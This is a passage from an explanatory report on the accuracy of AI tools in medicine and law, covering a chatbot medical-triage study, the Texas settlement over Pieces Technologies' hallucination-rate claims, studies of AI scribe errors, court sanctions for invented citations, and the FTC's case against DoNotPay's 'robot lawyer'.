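Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person should consider. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses.

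The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Chose the right level of care, working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversations with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing the level of care, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

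Part of the trouble was that people gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out information needed for a correct answer, and participants supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. People also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 38.7% of the conditions correct.

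The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Common ways of testing models would have missed most of this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions matched to a scenario when the people using them scored below 20% on the scenario itself. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by having ordinary clinic staff operate the software.

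However, the participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each for taking part. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. Newer models may ask better questions, which would address one of the main failures, so the study cannot show how well people do with late-2026 chatbots.

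Later studies tested newer models, but without human users. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, chose correctly among emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. All three made major safety errors and sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

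Bean and colleagues want developers and regulators to test chatbots with real users before releasing them for health care. The FDA could require such testing only for products it treats as devices, and it has not yet decided how to evaluate devices that use generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no change in policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, including some about judging a device by its competencies before it goes on sale. That approach might work better than a single pair of accuracy rates for a model that answers open-ended questions.

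The paper also discusses ranking products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to exclude software that falls outside the statutory definition of a device. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency had received more than 500 comments by early November, with widely differing advice.

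## AI-written patient notes in Texas hospitals

Much of the AI in hospitals drafts notes from recorded consultations or summarizes long patient records. It doesn't recommend a diagnosis or treatment, and it usually falls outside device regulation. The next doctor may take its output as fact, so a made-up drug or a missing allergy can still hurt a patient. In 2024, Texas used its ordinary consumer protection law to act against a maker of such software over the company's advertising.

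### The advertised rate and the settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that read patients' records and wrote running summaries of their condition and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* also quotes the company's claim that the product drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

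Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024. His office had concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety (Texas Attorney General, 2024). The announcement did not include the state's own estimate of the error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how inaccurate the state thought the figures were.

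The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, which the parties filed for a district court's approval in late August, as Holland & Knight (2024) report. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each deceptive act, but Pieces paid nothing, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) sets out what the company agreed to do:

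- For five years, whenever it advertises an accuracy figure, it must define the measure and explain how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
- It may not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods, or hide payments to people who endorse them.
- It must tell customers what type of data and models it used in training, what the product is for, and which known limitations or misuses could injure a patient.

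None of this sets a maximum error rate. Pieces could lawfully sell a much less accurate product if it described the accuracy honestly.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company objected that the agreement never mentions safety and concerns only how it reported its rates. It said it had spent several years developing its own way of classifying errors by severity because the industry had no common one. No court ruled on the dispute. Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces and put its note-taking technology into a product called SmarterNotes, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

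### What one error in 100,000 could mean

To interpret an error rate, readers need to know whether it is per summary or per statement, and whether the company counts errors before or after its staff correct the drafts. Suppose software writes 100,000 summaries of 20 statements each. The first drafts contain 500 severe errors, each in a different summary, and reviewers fix 480 of them before any hospital sees the text.

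| | Before review (500 errors) | After review (20 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Per summary | 1 in 200 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Per statement | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

All four figures are correct, but the lowest is 1/500 of the highest. A hospital that mistook "one in 100,000" for the rate per summary would expect one bad summary in this batch, which contains 20.

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) put its hallucination rate at "<.001" in a headline and its severe hallucination rate at "less than 0.1%" in the text. Both figures equal one in 1,000, which is 100 times the rate in the later advertising. Readers had to guess whether Pieces had improved the software or changed the measure. In the 2023 release, the company described human supervision as part of the method but did not make clear whether it measured the rate before or after people stepped in. By the time of the settlement, it had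 produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If both rates are per summary, the 2023 rate would allow up to 5,400 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries, and the later rate up to 54.

A hallucination rate leaves out omissions, so a summary that dropped a penicillin allergy would count as error-free. The rate also depends on how "hallucination" is defined. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a 2026 paper from a vendor's research team, reports a rate of 35.2% when any unstated inference counts, and 9.1% on the same notes when clinically reasonable inferences do not.

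A severe error rate as low as one in 100,000 also takes a lot of work to prove. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below that level, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, the checking would take 10,000 hours.

### The doctor who signs

Suppose the software omits a patient's penicillin allergy from a summary, a hospital doctor relies on the summary and prescribes amoxicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. To win a negligence claim, she must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured her as a result. A doctor owes a duty to his own patient. She will normally need another doctor to testify about what a competent doctor would have done.

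The case depends on what a competent doctor would have done, not just on the error in the summary. An expert would probably testify that a competent doctor checks the allergy list before prescribing a penicillin, whatever a summary contains. The claim would be weaker if the software had instead left out one line from a nurse's note written nine days earlier, because a careful doctor writing his own summary might also have missed it. The doctor might argue that he reasonably trusted a product with an advertised error rate of one in 100,000. That argument would be weaker once the vendor had told the hospital about the product's limitations, as the settlement requires.

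Licensing boards can act even if nobody was injured. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state agencies that license American doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. Under the policy, physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm, and failing to apply human judgement to AI output is a breach of professional duty. The federation cannot discipline doctors, so the policy has force only to the extent that state boards apply it. The Texas statute that requires practitioners to review records made by diagnostic AI took effect in September 2025, a year after the settlement. It is unclear whether the statute covers software that only summarises.

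*Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) points out that clinicians are legally responsible for a note's accuracy even though vendors control the system's design and updates. A doctor can't inspect the model and may not know when the vendor has changed it.

California also relies on human review. Its Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must begin with a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. No notice is needed if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover appointment reminders, bills, or notes that stay in the chart for other doctors.

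AB 3030 sets no accuracy standard and does not define how thorough a review must be. A nurse who skims 150 replies in an afternoon removes the notice from all of them, so patients have no reason to doubt the ones she misread.

### Error rates in recent studies

Published error rates are far above one in 100,000. However, most of them are for AI scribes, which write notes from audio of a consultation, rather than for software that summarises hospital records.

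*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost et al., 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They found omissions in 18% of the rated notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that posed a serious or imminent risk if uncorrected, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that the doctor had never given. But the doctors were volunteers, and each rated notes of their own visits, typically about four hours later and without a second reviewer, so they may have missed some errors.

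In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial AI scribes. The lead author works at Composo, which makes tools for evaluating AI. An AI model proposed possible errors in the 565 resulting notes. Two models then rejected every proposed error they could defensibly reject, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error remained in 31.3% of notes. Some notes of telephone calls recorded a physical examination, and one named a patient "Gemzar", after a chemotherapy drug. One doctor upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and another upheld 12 of 12. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some invented names and dates. Excluding invented names and dates, the rate is 24.8%.

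In a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 27.8%. When the researchers instead told one of the panel's models to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before sign-off, it found errors in 96.5%. This supports Pieces' complaint that the industry has no common measure. It also supports Texas's remedy, because a buyer can learn little from an error rate without knowing how the company counted errors.

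Ontario tested 20 AI scribes when choosing approved suppliers, and the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised the results. Nine of the 20 fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed and 17 missed important mental health details, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. These are numbers of products that failed at least once in a small number of tests, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate per note. The figures cover tools in use up to the summer of 2025, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026).

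Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, and few studies compare their notes with AI-written ones. In one Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standard primary care visits. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were AI-written, scored the human notes higher for all five visits, UW Medicine reports. For a patient with back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. However, clinicians writing from a recording for a study may take more care than they would between patients.

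The study closest to the Pieces product had more encouraging results. For ten weeks, an AI system at a Stanford hospital drafted overnight summaries of patients' stays, which doctors could use, edit or ignore. Stanford University (2026) says its hospital doctors designed the format. Epocrates reports that the doctors used the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges, and that they rated 88 of 100 summaries as having no potential for harm and one as having potential for moderate harm. A sample of 100 is far too small to detect an error that occurs once in 100,000 summaries, or even once in 1,000.

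### Whether review catches the errors

A doctor who signs 20 notes a day for 220 days a year signs 4,400 a year. At the UC Davis rate of 5.3%, about 233 of them would contain a serious error. That is roughly one a day, which is often enough to keep her reading carefully. If one note in 100,000 had a serious error, she would see one about every 23 years. Reading each note for a minute, she would read for almost 1,700 hours for each serious error she had a chance to catch.

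Few people would stay alert for that long, so a more accurate tool may not improve the final record. If 5% of drafts have a serious error and doctors catch 90% of them (the catch rates here are invented), 0.5% of signed notes are wrong. If a better tool cuts the share of drafts with errors to 1%, but doctors relax and catch only 40%, 0.6% of signed notes are wrong. Fox and colleagues report in *One note in three* that delegates at a workshop held by Britain's medicines regulator worried about this effect. The regulator has some reason to care, because it treats scribes that summarise consultations as outside device rules on the basis that a clinician reviews the note.

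There is evidence that review works. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports an experiment with simulated consultations in which doctors overseeing a medical AI system could consistently correct information it had made up. *For the record* cites a study of speech recognition, an older technology that transcribes dictation, in which clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after review. The UC Davis doctors also seem to have read most of their notes. They found no fault with 68% of the notes they rated. Of the 960 notes with editing data, however, they left only 14.9% unchanged, so they must have edited many drafts that had nothing seriously wrong with them.

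Doctors differ widely in how much they edit AI-written notes. At UC Davis, the average share of words a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In a survey of 141 British family doctors who use AI notes, *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 41% correct nearly all their notes and 16% correct a tenth or fewer. Some doctors who correct few notes may have better software or simpler patients, and others may not be checking the notes.

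Omissions are harder to catch, because a missing allergy leaves nothing in the note that looks wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an experiment in which people found only 50.4% of omissions even with the source text beside them. AI checkers did worse in the researchers' own tests. When the researchers removed a fact from a note, eight checker designs picked the damaged version over the intact one about half the time. A method that listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A cheaper version caught 36.9% but raised more false alarms.

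A doctor who has just seen a patient can compare an AI scribe's note with her memory, but a night doctor reading an AI summary of someone he has never met would have to open the full record to find what it leaves out. The summary would then save him no time. Recordings of visits would help in checking scribes' notes, but the US Government Accountability Office found that some tools may not keep them, which it said limits independent checks.

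Fox and colleagues suggest in *One note in three* that doctors focus their checks on the places where serious errors cluster. These include allergies, drug doses, examinations that could not have taken place during the visit, and plans recorded as already carried out, such as a heart tracing that the patient has yet to book. This takes less time than rereading the whole note, and a hospital could test it by planting known errors in practice notes and counting how many its doctors find.

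## Invented citations in court filings

A lawyer can check whether a case exists in about a minute, which is far less work than checking an AI summary against a hospital record. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about 30 years' experience, looked for one of the cases he was citing, could not find it and relied on it anyway.

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss his claim, arguing that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point and then asked for cases. In *Mata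 v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them. Castel searched and could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

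The lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written. One supposed decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese but became a claim by Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Its citation belonged to an unrelated case. Another decision cited itself as precedent. Schwartz did not admit that the cases came from ChatGPT until 25 May.

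In June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had owned up soon after Avianca's reply.

### What a signature certifies

Castel acted under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs or files a court paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. An invented opinion is not existing law. But Rule 11 requires reasonable care, so a lawyer who researches a point properly and gets it wrong has not broken the rule. The rule also covers people who represent themselves.

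Whether a lawyer is sanctioned depends partly on who raises the problem. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer can avoid them by withdrawing or correcting the filing within 21 days. If she doesn't, the judge need only find that the filing was objectively unreasonable. In *Mata* the judge acted on his own initiative, and precedent in New York's federal courts then required him to find bad faith, which meant more than careless research. He found it because LoDuca had made no inquiry at all, and Schwartz had good reason to suspect the citations were fake but avoided confirming it.

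Lawyers also answer to their state's version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which support discipline in four main ways:

- Rule 1.1 requires competence, including the thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. An official comment adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.
- Rule 3.3, the duty of candour to the court, covers only false statements that a lawyer knowingly makes or leaves uncorrected. A lawyer whom a chatbot has fooled does not breach it by filing the brief, but she does if she learns the truth and keeps quiet.
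- Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers and staff follow the rules.
- Rule 8.4(c) forbids dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation.

The association's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion of July 2024. It took the view that even an unintentional misstatement to a court can involve misrepresentation. However, it refused to fix one level of checking for all work. How much a lawyer must verify "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", in a passage quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. (GAI is generative AI.)

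If a lawyer uses an AI tool to summarise 400 leases, the opinion does not necessarily require her to read them all, provided she has already checked the tool's summaries against a sample of the leases and found them accurate. A tool built for legal work may also need less checking than a general-purpose chatbot, especially if she has used it for some time without trouble.

The opinion gives lawyers much less leeway with court filings. It expects them to review AI output, including the citations and analysis, and correct any errors before giving it to a court. A tool's good record might therefore justify checking only a sample of the leases, but not of the citations in a brief. This seems sensible, because a brief might have 20 citations and a judge could rely on any of them. For other work, the flexible standard is harder to apply, because few lawyers know a tool's error rate on their own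 kind of task and the opinion gives no figure to compare it with.

### Heavier threats in London and Alabama

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In the first, a homeless man's claim against a council, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done using AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

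The court said it could publicly admonish a lawyer, make a costs order, strike out a case, refer the lawyer to a regulator or start contempt proceedings. It could also refer the worst cases to the police, because deliberately giving a court false material to interfere with justice is a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The barrister denied using AI to find the cases. The judges concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included invented cases, and that her conduct met the threshold for contempt either way. They declined to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about her training and supervision, but they referred both lawyers to their regulators. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not worked.

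A month later, Judge Anna Manasco chose harsher penalties than fines in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's suit against Alabama's former prisons commissioner. A lawyer at Butler Snow, the large firm defending the commissioner, had added ChatGPT's citations to two motions without checking them, and two colleagues had let the motions be filed under their names. Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give her decision to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in their other pending cases. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers, because there were so many earlier cases to cite. She relied on the court's inherent power because Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence. She did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI.

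The English threats are graver on paper, but Manasco's order probably did more immediate damage to the lawyers concerned.

### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has tracked such decisions since April 2025. He had counted 206 by July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

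Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin says he also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry may involve no penalty beyond a warning. The database omits invented citations that nobody noticed, so it cannot show what share of filings contain them.

In October 2026 Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (about 60%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (about 40%) involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

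The worldwide quarterly count may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Some of the fall could disappear as Charlotin finds older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, so if only 117 decisions date from the fourth quarter, at least 33 of the additions must be older. But he would have to find 86 more cases from the third quarter for it to match the first.

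British numbers are smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

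### Rulings of 2026

In 2026, several American appeals courts tied the penalty for invented citations to what the lawyer did after someone spotted the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before the court for six months. According to Vaquill's account of the ruling, they might have received lesser sanctions if they had apologized early and disclosed their use of AI.

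Deleting an invented case from a brief is not enough if the false statement of law remains. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal court called that a cover-up. Fines and fee awards in the case reached $110,204 by March 2026, the largest American total for lawyers in Vaquill's October count. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), a Delaware lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, removed the quotation marks and left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. In November the court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally.

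Specialist software is no defence either. In *Farris* (April), a lawyer used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the owner of the legal database Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

The duty applies whether or not a lawyer used AI, as the Nebraska Supreme Court made clear in *State v. Smith* on 4 December. A criminal appeal brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but said she had not used generative AI for that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never determined where the citations came from. The court struck them out, along with the arguments that relied on them, and referred her for possible discipline. A judge can decide such a case without understanding language models, but a borrower who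 suspects that a lender gave a false reason for refusing a loan needs the lender's records.

Courts do not always punish lawyers for invented citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care. The dissent found "an astonishing number" of wrong or hallucinated citations and called for sanctions.

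### How often legal research tools are wrong

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested in 2024 whether lawyers could avoid the problem by buying better tools. A journal published their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, the following year. The researchers put 202 legal questions to three commercial products and to GPT-4. These included general questions, questions that depended on a particular place or date, questions about simple facts, and questions with a false premise. They graded each answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it misstated the law or facts, or cited a source that did not support what it said.

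The commercial products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a database of real documents and gives the results to the model. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI still hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, with no legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Later papers sometimes misreport these figures. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), for instance, describes the 17–33% as the share of responses with false citations, but in many of the errors the software misdescribed real cases.

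All of these products have changed since the test, so its results are out of date. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises a review by Charlotin, who found that most vendors had made exaggerated marketing claims about hallucinations and later backed away from them, at least implicitly.

In newer tests, results vary greatly with the model and whether it searches. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of citations that were invented fell sharply from GPT-3.5 to early versions of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which is now about a year old. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented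 citation if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that chance.

*NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai statutes in November. With a search tool available, all 13 proprietary models invented no citations or almost none. Several small models that rarely or never used the tool, including one trained specially for legal work, invented close to a fifth of the sections they cited.

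The measured rate of invented citations depends on the list of real cases that researchers check against. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* scored the same text from four systems twice, using two versions of one country's court registry built ten weeks apart. The measured hallucination rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the systems changed. Most of the citations counted as invented the first time were real but missing from that version of the registry.

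AI can also help to catch these errors. Liu and colleagues took 1,300 excerpts, most of them from genuine appeal briefs filed before language models were common, and planted errors in 1,107 of the 4,499 citations (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, found 82.8% of the errors overall.

| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
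| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case is real but does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inexact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The results for page numbers were so poor because free databases often lack the official pagination. The detection rates also don't account for false alarms. As with the diabetic eye test, these would make up a larger share of the positive results in a normal brief, where errors are rarer.

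### Why clear rules did not stop it

Wider use of AI is probably the largest cause of the rise. The rules hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, while AI became ordinary office software. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If many more people draft with AI and only a small share fail to check the output, the number of invented citations can rise even as the tools improve.

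Better detection accounts for some of the increase. Opposing lawyers now know to look, and Charlotin started collecting cases only in 2025, so his early counts are surely incomplete. A writer at Above the Law argues that before ChatGPT, misquotation seldom led anyone to mention Rule 11. The experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this in a small way, since GPT-5 found more than ten citation errors in the old briefs that their human authors had missed. But those were slips, such as writing volume 216 instead of 276. Wholly invented cases were very rare before generative AI, and lawyers who could not find a cited case would have complained then too, as Avianca's lawyers did.

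Financial penalties have been a weak deterrent. Of the 587 American entries for lawyers, only 158 record a sum above a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. Suppose a lawyer saves two hours by not checking citations, at $300 an hour, and the chance of a $3,000 fine is one in 50 (an invented figure). The expected fine is $60, while the time saved is worth $600. A suspension or a lost client would cost far more. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Charlotin as saying that some lawyers even win despite the hallucinations, because they were right on the merits.

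However, few of these lawyers seem to have weighed the risk. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer in April 2026 who had promised not to repeat the error and then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". That looks more like the misplaced trust that worries hospitals, and a larger fine does little to deter someone who does not believe he is taking a risk. The number of cases involving lawyers also kept rising after *Johnson v. Dunn*, although nobody can know how many there would have been without it.

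People without lawyers make up most of the American cases. Rule 11 binds them, and judges can dismiss their claims or order them to pay costs, but they are under no professional code and have no licence to lose. Many use free chatbots because they cannot afford a lawyer. Liu and colleagues found that courts' guides for such litigants do not mention hallucinations, and many American opinions are behind paywalls. In Canada, a free national database gives anyone access to most opinions, so a judge can fairly expect a litigant to look a case up. Self-represented litigants cannot explain the whole rise, though, because lawyers' cases grew quickly too.

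Charlotin largely credits better models for the fall in 2026. If he is right, they have done more than sanctions to reduce invented citations. Subtler errors may be replacing them. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that the Fifth Circuit said in *Fletcher* that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of law. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A clerk can catch an invented case by looking up its citation, and Liu and colleagues suggest that courts automate that check when they receive a filing, but finding a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client's case.

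## Companies answerable for their chatbots in the DoNotPay and Air Canada cases

Joshua Browder started DoNotPay in 2015 to help people fight traffic tickets. By 2023 the company was selling "the world's first robot lawyer", for $36 every two months, to people who wanted to avoid paying a lawyer. No lawyer signed its letters, so no lawyer risked losing a licence over errors in them. American regulators could still act against the company over its promises.

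A company can owe two separate accuracy duties over a chatbot. The first covers its claims to buyers about the software, such as "98% accurate" or "works like a lawyer". The second covers the answers the software gives customers on the company's behalf, such as the refund rules for a plane ticket. A company can break the law by exaggerating a chatbot's abilities even if the chatbot has never misled anyone, and describing the chatbot honestly may not spare it from damages for a wrong answer.

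### How the FTC judges a claim about AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a statute that forbids unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. The FTC (1983) set out a three-part test for deception in a policy statement.

- There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC need not show that it actually misled anyone.
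- The FTC takes the view of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A bakery does not deceive people by selling "Danish pastry" made in America, even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
- The point must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes this for express claims, and usually for claims about safety, cost or how well a product works.

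The company's motive is irrelevant, as Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, points out.

Advertisers also need evidence for their claims before they make them. The FTC reasons that making an objective claim implies having a reasonable basis for it, so a company without one deceives its customers. A company that advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. If an advertisement doesn't say what evidence supports it, the evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider reasonable. Running tests afterwards doesn't undo the violation, although the FTC says it is often inappropriate to sue over a claim that has since been proved true.

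### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

The FTC's *Complaint* describes a subscriber who used DoNotPay to sue over an assault. The chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident. It later invited further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply whatever the subscriber typed. It then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be costly.

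DoNotPay had connected its service to OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the FTC, no part of the service had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law. The company's employees had not tested most of the legal features for quality and accuracy, and it had hired no lawyers to do so.

DoNotPay made more specific claims than "robot lawyer", which might pass on its own as puffery, obvious exaggeration that the FTC generally ignores because ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. The company also promised an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to the customer's case and "perfectly valid legal documents". A reasonable customer could take this to mean that the software applied the law to her facts. That claim was material because it described what she was paying for. The website also credited the *Los Angeles Times* with a glowing quotation that came from a high-school student's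 opinion piece on a site the newspaper ran for young people.

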